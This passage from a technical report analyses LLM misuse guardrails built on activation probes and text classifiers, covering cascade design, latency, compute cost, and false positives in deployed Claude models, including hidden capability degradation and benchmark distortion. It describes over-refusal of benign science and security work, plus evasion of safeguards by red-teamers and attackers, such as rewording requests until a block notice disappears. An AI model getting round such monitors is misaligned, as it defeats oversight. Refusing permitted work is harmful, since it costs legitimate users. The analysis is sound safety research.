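where $r$ is the time the monitor takes for a decision and $g$ is the time the model takes to write a token. If $\rho$ is below 1, the decision arrives before the next token is due, and the user notices no delay.

A text classifier can meet this condition if the model it guards writes slowly enough. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a text classifier that scores responses token by token, takes 22 to 24 milliseconds per step on an Nvidia H100 chip, even with 64 responses at once. It would keep pace with a model that writes 40 tokens a second, which takes 25 milliseconds per token, but would slow down one that writes 100 tokens a second.

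Checking less often is another solution. *SentGuard* (2026) checks a response in chunks of about ten tokens. Each check takes 36 milliseconds and runs while the model writes the next chunk. At 320 tokens a second, the model gets slightly ahead of the guard, and the total delay is about 100 milliseconds. If the model waited for every check, the delay would be 5.6 times as long. However, a harmful chunk may be complete before the guard has checked it, so the operator has to hold each chunk back until its check finishes.

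Monitors that use activations usually add less latency than text classifiers, but the amount varies. *Kelp* added 0.4 to 0.6 milliseconds per token. *ADTGuard* added 2.3 milliseconds per token, or about 2.4 seconds over a 1,024-token response that otherwise takes 19 seconds.

When a case goes to a second check, the second classifier has usually not seen the conversation and must read all of it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that text guards took nearly 500 milliseconds to process a 10,000-token response, while its own probe took about 25 milliseconds regardless of length. During a long second check, the operator can either pause the answer or keep sending text that it may have to withdraw. Cunningham and colleagues do not say which Anthropic does.

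Refusal rates don't include the delays caused by the second check. Suppose the answer pauses for half a second while that check runs. If the probe escalates 5.5% of exchanges, the average delay is only 28 milliseconds, but 55,000 exchanges in a million pause for half a second, and nearly all of them are acceptable. The same users would probably wait repeatedly, since a probe that reacts to technical language will escalate much of a scientist's work.

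### What each method requires from the operator

A probe needs software that can read activations while the model serves many users. One probe is small, but an operator may want separate ones for weapons, fraud, self-harm and many other risks. *GateWatch* (2026) notes that running many conventional probes at once takes a lot of computing resources because of their weights. It replaces these probes with short logical rules over selected features, and it ran 1,000 such monitors alongside a model in a stress test.

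Each new model also needs a new probe, because the numbers in its activations have different meanings. Shire and Kim found that even an update to the same model can move a probe's false positive rate well away from its target. A text classifier can work on a new model without retraining, although its threshold may need adjustment if the new model writes differently.

The text classifier Prompt Guard can process at most 512 tokens at a time, so Fomin split longer prompts into pieces and used the highest score. Like taking the maximum over a prompt's tokens, this gives a long benign document more chances to trigger a false alarm.

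### Anthropic's cascade, step by step

Cunningham and colleagues built their cascade to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. While the model reads the prompt and writes its answer, a linear probe scores its activations at every token and smooths the scores.
2. If the smoothed score stays below a first threshold, the answer continues. This happened in about 94.5% of exchanges.
3. If the score passes the threshold, a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the prompt and the response together.
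4. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result passes a second threshold.

The combined score is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Both inputs are raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, so they can be any positive or negative number. Suppose the second threshold is 0. If the probe's score is 3 and the classifier's is −4, the result is $1.65 - 1.80 = -0.15$ and the answer continues. If the probe's score is 4 and the classifier's is still −4, the result is 0.40 and the system refuses, although the classifier's score indicates a clearly harmless exchange.

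The probe therefore influences the outcome twice, first by escalating the exchange and then by contributing slightly more than half of the final score. A benign request that gets a very high probe score needs a very low text classifier score to pass. This could matter for scientists, whose benign requests the probe flagged more often. A cascade that used only the text classifier's score for the final decision would protect them better from the probe's mistakes, but it would lose the gain from combining the scores.

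Combining a probe with a text classifier produced a large gain in Anthropic's tests. Cunningham and colleagues took a weighted average of the scores from different pairs of classifiers and set each pair to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier together let through fewer recorded attacks than either did alone, and fewer than a pair of text classifiers that took more compute. This is probably because the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes, since their scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of the two text classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues also found that adding a text classifier improved the probe's results, even when the classifier had only 1 billion parameters and was weaker than the probe. The exact size of Anthropic's gain is uncertain because the researchers chose each pair's weights on the test data, although equal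 weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier.

### Where the savings come from

The average cost of a two-stage cascade is

$$C = c_1 + e\, c_2$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the first stage, $c_2$ the cost of the second and $e$ the share of traffic escalated. Before using probes, Anthropic had a cascade of two text classifiers. The first cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. With $c_2$ set to 1, the total was $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$, and the first stage accounted for 77% of it.

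A probe makes $c_1$ almost zero. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, the total is about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier total. The text classifier accounts for nearly all of this, so reducing the total further would require escalating less traffic or using a smaller second stage.

By the same calculation, the cascade uses about an eighteenth of the compute needed to run the Haiku-based classifier on everything. In a test on recorded exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues found that a similar cascade could be more robust than that classifier with a hundredth of the compute. That would require escalating only about 1% of exchanges, whereas the production system escalates more than 5%.

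The table compares Anthropic's four systems. Compute is relative to the first one, a rebuilt version of Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers.

| System | Model protected | Relative compute | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
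| Probe-based cascade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the previous generation's overhead, not of the compute used to run Claude. Anthropic put the overhead of its original classifiers at 23.7% of the model's own compute. If the rebuilt version uses about the same amount, the probe-based cascade adds 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The share would probably be higher for a smaller model, because the second stage would use more compute relative to the model it protects.

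### What the refusal rates show

Anthropic announced that the refusal rate on harmless queries fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, a drop of 87%. The 0.38% figure is for the original system of early 2025. The rebuilt version in the table, which also uses separate input and output classifiers and no probe, had a refusal rate of 0.073%. About 93% of the reduction therefore came before Anthropic added exchange classifiers, a cascade or a probe. Changes in training data, thresholds or traffic could all have contributed, and the paper does not separate their effects.

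In the table, the system with a probe had a higher refusal rate (0.050%) than the cascade without one (0.036%). The increase can't be attributed to the probe, because the two systems protected different models at different times, and a refusal rate depends on where the developer sets the threshold. Anthropic could presumably have lowered the probe system's rate to 0.036% by accepting more missed attacks.

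If the difference did come from the probe, including the probe would save the operator compute equal to nearly 6% of the model's, but would cause up to 140 more refusals per million requests. The cascade without a probe adds about 6.6% to the model's compute, by the same conversion as above, and the one with a probe adds 0.8%. An operator who finds the extra refusals unacceptable could use part of the saved compute for a stronger second stage.

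The announcement describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but it is a flag rate on unlabelled traffic and may include correct refusals. Some of the extra 140 could be attacks that the other cascade would have missed, so the higher rate may partly reflect better protection. Labelling a random sample of refused exchanges from each system would show how many were harmless, but Anthropic has not published such a sample.

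The source of the 0.050% is also slightly unclear. The main text attributes it to the shadow deployment, which ran from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, but a figure caption attributes the refusal rates for all four systems to the first week after deployment. In the abstract of a conference version, Cunningham and colleagues present the cascade without a probe as the production system, with a refusal rate of 0.036%, and describe the probes as an exploration of techniques that need less compute. A refusal rate quoted for Constitutional Classifiers++ is therefore ambiguous unless the specific system is named.

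### Gemini's two-threshold cascade

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade that lets the probe decide clear cases in both directions. With a lower threshold $t_0$ and an upper threshold $t_1$, the rule is

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{benign} & \text{if the probe's score is at most } t_0 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if it is between } t_0 \text{ and } t_1 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if it is at least } t_1 \end{cases}$$

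To find good thresholds, they started with a system that sends every prompt to the language model. They then gradually had the probe classify the prompts with the lowest and highest scores instead, at each step choosing the change that added the least error per call saved. Some steps reduced the error because the probe correctly classified prompts that the language model got wrong.

The best combination of the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either had alone. Flash was a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though the researchers left out the cost of Pro's reasoning. The results got worse when the language model received more prompts than it did in the best combination.

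The cost of this cascade is less clear. Kramár and colleagues say in the main text that it defers about 8% of prompts to Flash, but an appendix says about 3%. They estimate that it costs roughly 2% as much as using Flash for everything. If all prompts cost the same, the deferred prompts alone would cost about 8% or 3% as much. The 2% figure is possible if the deferred prompts were shorter than average, which is plausible in a test set where some prompts have nearly a million tokens.

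The evidence that the cascade is more accurate is also weak. Most of the combinations have overlapping error bars, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution about their ranking. They also chose the best combinations by trying thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the selected combinations look more accurate than they would be on new data. The saving in compute is much larger than these uncertainties, so the evidence that the cascade can approach Flash's accuracy with less compute is stronger than the evidence that it can exceed that accuracy.

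For benign users, the important difference from Anthropic's design is the upper threshold. The false positive rate has two parts:

$$F = F_{\text{high}} + F_{\text{middle}} \times F_{\text{model}}$$

Here $F_{\text{high}}$ is the share of benign requests that score at least $t_1$, $F_{\text{middle}}$ is the share that fall between the thresholds, and $F_{\text{model}}$ is the share of those in between that the language model flags. Suppose 0.1% of benign requests score above $t_1$, 8% fall in between, and the language model flags 1% of these. The total is $0.1\% + 0.08\% = 0.18\%$, and the language model never checks more than half of these false alarms. Raising $t_1$ sends them to the language model and adds little compute, because so few requests score that high.

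### Choosing which requests to escalate

McKenzie and colleagues send the requests whose probe scores are closest to the median to a text-based monitor, then average the two scores for those requests. In their tests, this often matched the accuracy of the monitor alone with a half to a third of the compute. For example, running a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on only the 40% of conversations where the probe was least certain worked as well as running it on all of them.

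This rule works because half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median score lies near the boundary between the two classes. In real traffic with one harmful request in 10,000, the median request is ordinary, so escalating the middle 8% would send harmless conversations to the second check and leave the highest-scoring conversations to the probe alone. An operator needs to place the escalation band near the top of the scores, as Anthropic does with its single threshold.

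The first stage can also detect a topic instead of an attack. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has used a fast classifier that detects biology and passes those conversations to one that uses more compute. A topic filter is harder to evade with clever framing, but it escalates every biologist's work, so the second stage alone determines how often biologists get a false refusal.

Under any rule, the second stage never receives an attack that the first stage lets through. If the probe escalates 95% of attacks and the second stage stops 90% of those, the cascade stops 85.5%, and even a perfect second stage would stop only 95%. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold in its cascade of text classifiers low enough to escalate the vast majority of its recorded attacks. Lowering that threshold further increases compute and the number of users who may have to wait, but it adds few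 refusals as long as the second stage classifies the extra benign requests correctly.

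## What false positives have cost in deployed systems

Most of the public evidence about the problems that a guardrail's mistakes cause comes from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 has several safeguards, but Anthropic has documented only one that detects misuse by reading activations. Evidence from the others shows how wrong decisions affect users but doesn't measure how well activation probes perform.

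### Which deployed safeguards use activations

Google's probes for Gemini and those Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 both read activations. Kramár and colleagues do not report how many Gemini users the deployed probes affect.

The Fable 5 system card describes a cascade against cyber misuse like the one Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a probe as the first stage and a text classifier as the second. The training data favoured long tasks by AI agents, because Anthropic considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

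Anthropic says Fable 5's biology classifiers are similar to its cyber classifiers, but describes them only as smaller AI systems. They may therefore also start with a probe, though Anthropic does not confirm this.

The first version of the system card listed steering vectors, prompt changes, and small adjustments to the model's weights as ways to weaken answers about developing rival models. Anthropic did not specify which method it used for which request.

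| Safeguard | How it detects misuse | What happens to a flagged request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, cyber misuse | Probes | Not described |
| Claude Opus 4.6, misuse | Probes | Flagged in real time, possibly blocked |
| Fable 5, cyber misuse | A probe, then a text classifier | Fallback or refusal |
| Fable 5, biology and chemistry | "Smaller AI systems" of an unspecified type | Fallback or refusal |
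| Fable 5, frontier-model development (first version) | Not described | Hidden degradation, possibly by steering |

### What the cyber safeguard prevents

Fable 5 shares its weights with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to vetted partners with some safeguards removed. In Anthropic's tests on Firefox vulnerabilities, Mythos 5 produced a complete working exploit in 88.4% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable 5's cyber safeguard fires, did so in 8.8%.

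An attacker sent to the fallback model therefore still gets some help, and loses only the extra help the original model would have given. A security engineer whose request the safeguard wrongly flags loses the same extra help. The loss is large for someone who needs a working exploit to prove that a bug is serious, and probably small for someone who wants a log file explained.

The safeguard reliably flags this kind of work when nobody is trying to evade it. It flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a test that uses vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The flag came only after 27 turns on average, so a legitimate user might also be well into a task when the model changes.

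Evading the safeguards is difficult but possible. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short offensive tasks using Fable 5, and 57% using Opus 4.8 with its default safeguards. Red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got answers to single cyberattack questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack, though not a complete long task.

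### Four ways to respond to a flagged request

A provider can refuse a flagged request, visibly switch to a weaker model, secretly weaken the answer, or exempt users whose identity and purpose it has checked. The same false positive does different harm in each case.

| Response | What a wrongly flagged user gets | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | That the safeguard fired |
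| Visible fallback | A weaker model's answer and a notice | That the safeguard fired |
| Hidden degradation | A worse answer without a notice | Little, unless they test the answers |
| Exemption | A normal answer, after verification | Nothing, unless they pass verification |

When a guardrail flags a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, Opus answers instead and a notice names Opus as the model. Developers using the API get a refusal with a category explaining the reason, unless they have turned on fallback. If a company builds a product on the API and overlooks this setting, its customers get refusals where app users would get answers from Opus.

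A single false positive can affect more than one answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, after a safeguard flags a request, the app stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Even then, Fable 5 may fall back again because the flagged request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files, web search results and saved memories, so a user can lose access to Fable 5 because of text they did not write. For example, a lawyer who uploads an expert report on poisoning and asks about court deadlines might trigger the biology classifier.

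A false positive can also cost money. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output by its classifiers for biology, frontier-model development or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers), but not for those blocked before any output in other categories. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. At Fable 5's base price of $10 per million input tokens, a wrongly blocked request with 100,000 tokens would cost up to about $1, and Anthropic charges separately for the Opus answer.

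Standard tests of over-refusal don't measure most of these costs. Anthropic found that Fable 5, with its classifiers and model switching active, declined 0.01% of sensitive but acceptable requests through the API without a system prompt and 0.49% in the Claude app. These tests count refusals, so a request that Opus answered as the fallback would count as a success.

### The hidden limits of June 2026

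In one paragraph of Fable 5's first system card, which was 319 pages long, Anthropic disclosed that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as requests to build the systems that train them or to design specialised chips. Unlike the restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, this one would not be visible to users, who would still get answers, but worse ones.

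Willison quotes Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That is 300 requests in a million, but the share could be much higher for the organisations affected. If they made up 0.1% of customers, each sent an average amount of traffic and together accounted for all the affected requests, about 30% of their requests would have received a weakened answer. If they instead sent 1% of all traffic, the share would have been 3%.

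Software developers and AI researchers began to object within hours. Ready (2026) argued in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that ordinary companies now do work that only AI laboratories did a few years ago. Ready had trained a ranking model for a small travel app and saw no clear line between such work and frontier development. A developer who gets bad advice from Fable 5 on this kind of project can't tell whether the model is confused, the problem is unsolvable or a hidden policy has taken effect.

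*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, suggested that it would hold back researchers building AI for work on cancer or Alzheimer's disease. The critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

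Anthropic justified the restriction by arguing that other developers might use Fable 5 to build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but an unenforced rule mainly restrains developers who are willing to follow it. Anthropic also acknowledged in the system card that it was uncertain how severe the risk from faster AI development was.

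Anthropic's argument for keeping the safeguard secret was based on false positives. According to a post that Willison (2026) quotes, a visible safeguard takes time to get right because it has to withstand probing by attackers, whereas Anthropic could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. A notice tells an attacker whether each attempt triggered the safeguard, so they can reword a request until the notice disappears. To stop this, the developer also has to block requests near the boundary, many of which are legitimate. Without a notice, the attacker has to judge from the quality of the answer whether the safeguard fired.

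But secrecy protects least against the best-equipped attackers. A rival laboratory could send many versions of a request, run the resulting code and compare it with the output of other models. A small company probably would not have time for such tests, so it would be more likely to trust a weakened answer.

Each false positive also does more harm when the safeguard is hidden. Suppose a developer loses three hours trying to make a deliberately weakened answer work, but would lose only one minute if a notice explained that another model had answered. A visible safeguard could then have 180 times as many false positives before it wasted more of legitimate users' time. These figures are assumptions, but they show why a lower false positive rate was not enough to justify hidden limits.

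Secrecy also removes a source of corrections, because users can't report mistakes they don't know about. The 0.03% estimate was a flag rate, and Anthropic did not publish how many of the affected requests came from people building rival frontier models.

Within two days Anthropic reversed the policy. It apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped the whole category of restrictions.

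The extra false positives may have been temporary. By September, Anthropic listed frontier-model development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates, along with biology and distillation. It didn't publish the rates, so the rate for frontier-model development may still be higher than it would have been with the hidden version. But a visible safeguard evidently doesn't have to remain the least precise. This fits Anthropic's original explanation that the obstacle was the time needed to make a visible safeguard robust.

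### Fallbacks at launch and the August retuning

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered at least one fallback in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's earlier probe-based cascade would have refused, because the Fable 5 figure counts sessions instead of exchanges and Fable 5's safeguards cover far more subjects.

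The 5% covers all flagged sessions, and Anthropic did not publish how many of them it flagged wrongly. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Goldman.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes how the biology restrictions became a running joke, with one observer saying that Fable 5 still refused to explain how babies are made. Users also reported that harmless requests had stopped some sessions in the middle of a task.

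In early August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with one that caused about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its tests. Anthropic says the work took several weeks. The team first rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate restricted from permitted content, and described harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. The team then created new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

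Anthropic therefore changed its criteria for blocking requests rather than only raising the threshold. A higher threshold alone would have released the lowest-scoring blocked requests, whether they concerned a blood test or a step in culturing a virus. A classifier trained on new rules and examples can treat those two differently.

The new classifier caused about 15 biology fallbacks for every 100 under the old one. Anthropic evidently considered most of the other 85 unnecessary, though some had been deliberate because the old classifier included a wide safety margin.

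The 85% figure does not show whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. If one in 1,000 of the old fallbacks involved a harmful request, missing half of those would reduce the total number of fallbacks by only 0.05%. To judge the trade-off, an outsider would need both classifiers' detection rates on the same harmful requests, but Anthropic reports only that the new one "generally" fires on them.

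The improvement also mainly helped people who are not biologists. Fable 5 became more useful for interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms, studying biology and supporting clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The average rate can therefore fall sharply while the most affected users still have nearly the same problem.

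Anthropic defended launching with a strict classifier as an alternative to withholding the model. The first classifier was in use for roughly 40 days, not counting a suspension in June. When it wrongly flagged a question, users got an answer from Opus instead of Fable 5, whereas a delayed launch would have left everyone with Opus for all questions. This defence is weaker for API customers without fallback, whose applications got no answer when a question was flagged.

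### Distorted benchmark scores

Fable 5's safeguards also made it hard for outsiders to measure what the model can do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares how several testing organisations dealt with this.

Vals AI, which compares models on many benchmarks, published two scores for Fable 5 on each one. One used Opus 4.8's answer whenever Fable 5 refused, and the other counted each refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second with Opus 4.8's answers substituted, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures.

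The gap of 37.62 percentage points means the safeguards blocked at least 37.6% of the questions, since Opus answered that many correctly after a block. These are exam questions, so practically all the blocks were false positives.

The two scores also show how much the response to a false positive matters. Falling back to Opus lowered the score by at most 6.82 points compared with Fable 5 without safeguards, since no model can score above 100%. Refusing the same questions lowered it by a further 37.62 points. Fallback removes most of the harm of a false positive when Opus can answer the question, but it would remove very little on the Firefox test, where Opus was far weaker.

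On the Vals Index, the organisation's overall measure, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The index averages results over many kinds of work, so it shows almost none of the effect on science questions.

Other testers saw smaller but still significant distortions. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. The company counted Opus's answers in the score, so the published 64.9 reflects a mixture of two models.

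Agents' Last Exam tests AI agents on long tasks that require software tools. Its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, sometimes switching to Opus partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on those Opus took over. The tasks Opus took over were probably not much harder, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on the tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 24.0% on the full set. If 35% of tasks were diverted, the two pass rates would average 21.0%, but Fable 5 scored 22.0% on the full set, so the published figures probably use slightly different sets of tasks.

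Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch from Fable 5 to Opus in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. A company comparing models for its own use could miss the switch and attribute Opus's errors to Fable 5.

Anthropic began keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find and correct false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an independent test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it did not want Anthropic to keep its secret questions.

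### Blocked security work

Cybersecurity, the area where Anthropic has documented a probe, also appears to have the worst false positives. Anthropic warns users to expect high fallback rates even on routine security tasks. It lists the other three categories in which it blocks requests (biology, distillation and frontier-model development) as having the lowest false positive rates. This does not show that the probe causes the false positives, because the text classifier also affects the decision, and Anthropic deliberately blocks dual-use work and adds a wide safety margin.

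The cyber safeguard has also become stricter since launch. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals. Because Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a retrained classifier that flags harmless coding requests more often.

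The retrained classifier probably prevented little direct harm. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit in the report. Blocked requests fell back to Opus 4.8, so an attacker could have obtained much the same information from that model. The main benefit may have been that everyone regained access to Fable 5 after almost three weeks. When a classifier misses an attack, the provider may therefore have to deal with a government's reaction as well as the harm done by the attacker.

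Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. The company rates the cyber capabilities of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the strongest of any model it had released. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card, reports that Anthropic also increased the classifiers' safety margin. Restrictions tightened on security work and loosened on everyday biology questions.

Cisco's security research group, Talos, calls the delays caused by false positives a "safety penalty". *The safety penalty*, which it published in August 2026, argues that each refusal sends an analyst back to doing the work by hand, which matters most during an attack. Its main example is from July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. A commercial model refused to help Hugging Face investigate, and switching to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, delayed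 the company's response.

*ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, identifies the models that refused as Claude Opus and Fable. It cites Hugging Face's account that the safeguards treated analysing an exploit almost like using one. Neither report shows whether a probe, a text classifier or the models' own training caused the refusals. But the case does show a limit of falling back to a second model, which may have its own restrictions and refuse the same request.

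Talos also argues that attackers avoid refusals by choosing models with fewer restrictions. If so, correctly blocking an attacker only sends them to another model, while defenders are still delayed by false positives. The argument is strongest for tasks that unrestricted models already do well, and weaker for exploit development if no unrestricted model is as capable as Fable 5. Talos gives no measured refusal rates and advises security teams to collect their own.

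Individual developers have run into the same problem. In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), ./techtipsy describes asking Claude Code to look for simple security improvements in a product he works on. It found an oversight that could be fixed by changing one line, and then the safeguards stopped the session. He considered applying for an exemption but objected to the waiting time, the identity check and the data retention rules. Anthropic lost his trust, and the safeguard did not prevent the work, because he used GLM 5.3, another model with downloadable weights, to confirm the problem, fix it and check the result.

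### Exemptions for verified users

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the exemption that he turned down. Since October 2026 the program has had three tiers, which cover Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models but not Fable. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic limits Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. A verified security professional may therefore get a more permissive model instead of a more permissive version of Fable.

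| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised attacks, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
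| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Applicants need a government-issued identity document, and organisations must also verify their business. Every organisation must replace its API keys at least once a week and use multi-factor login. The Red Team tier also requires background checks and evidence such as professional certificates or an accreditation. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest tier.

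The programme requires data retention, but organisations already exempt for Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal use. The ./techtipsy post therefore overstates the requirement in claiming that applicants give up any such exemption. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days.

These terms suit a company with a permanent security team better than someone who meets a security problem once a year. Even the two-day target is too slow for an attack in progress, so a company has to apply before it needs the exemption. Security firms need further approval for each service they offer to customers, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly.

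Verification reduces false positives but does not eliminate them. Anthropic warns that approved users may still have permitted work refused or blocked. It also advises that everyday secure development, such as reviewing code or patching known problems, doesn't need an exemption. The one-line fix seems to belong in that category, so the right remedy for such cases is a more accurate safeguard, not an identity check.

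### What an operator should log, publish and let users appeal

To correct errors, an operator has to be able to reconstruct them. For every flagged request, it should record the score at each stage, the threshold, the classifier version, the category and the action taken. It should also record whether the trigger was in the user's own message or in a file, and whether the user then rephrased the request, switched back or gave up. If the guardrail steers the model, the operator should also log the vector, layer and strength, since they can't be determined from the text of the answer.

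The contents of the request are more sensitive than these technical details. An operator could delete the contents after a short period and keep the rest longer, so it could still compare versions of a guardrail. Customers who can't share their data at all might need a log on their own systems.

An operator can estimate how many of a guardrail's flags are wrong by having experts label a random sample of flagged sessions. Suppose the guardrail flags 5% of sessions, and experts find that 380 of 400 sampled ones (95%) were legitimate. Per million sessions, the guardrail then disrupts about 47,500 legitimate ones and correctly flags about 2,500, or 19 legitimate sessions disrupted for each correct flag. The sampling error on the 95% is only about two percentage points. A correct flag does not necessarily prevent harm, because the user may get what they need from the fallback model or from another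 company.

The operator should publish such estimates for each category and for the groups most affected, such as biologists and security staff. It should state whether it counts requests or sessions, and whether the detector reads activations. When it changes a classifier, it should publish the detection rate before and after, and the change in fallbacks. Benchmark results should include the share of tasks affected and two scores, one with the fallback and one that counts refusals as failures. Each answer should include, in machine-readable form, the name of the model that wrote it.

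Anthropic lets users report wrongly blocked requests through a feedback button and uses the reports to narrow its safeguards. A proper appeal would also give the user a case number and a decision by a set date, and would refund any charge if the block was wrong. The reviewer needn't reveal the score or the exact rule, since doing so would help attackers find the boundary. Appeals can't replace the random sample, because people who complain are not typical of affected users, many of whom will switch to another model instead.

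Telling users that a request was blocked lets them appeal, but it also gives attackers some information. The operator can make that information less useful, for example by slowing down accounts that trigger many blocks in a row. The operator should test such limits on legitimate users, since a malware analyst may also trigger repeated blocks.
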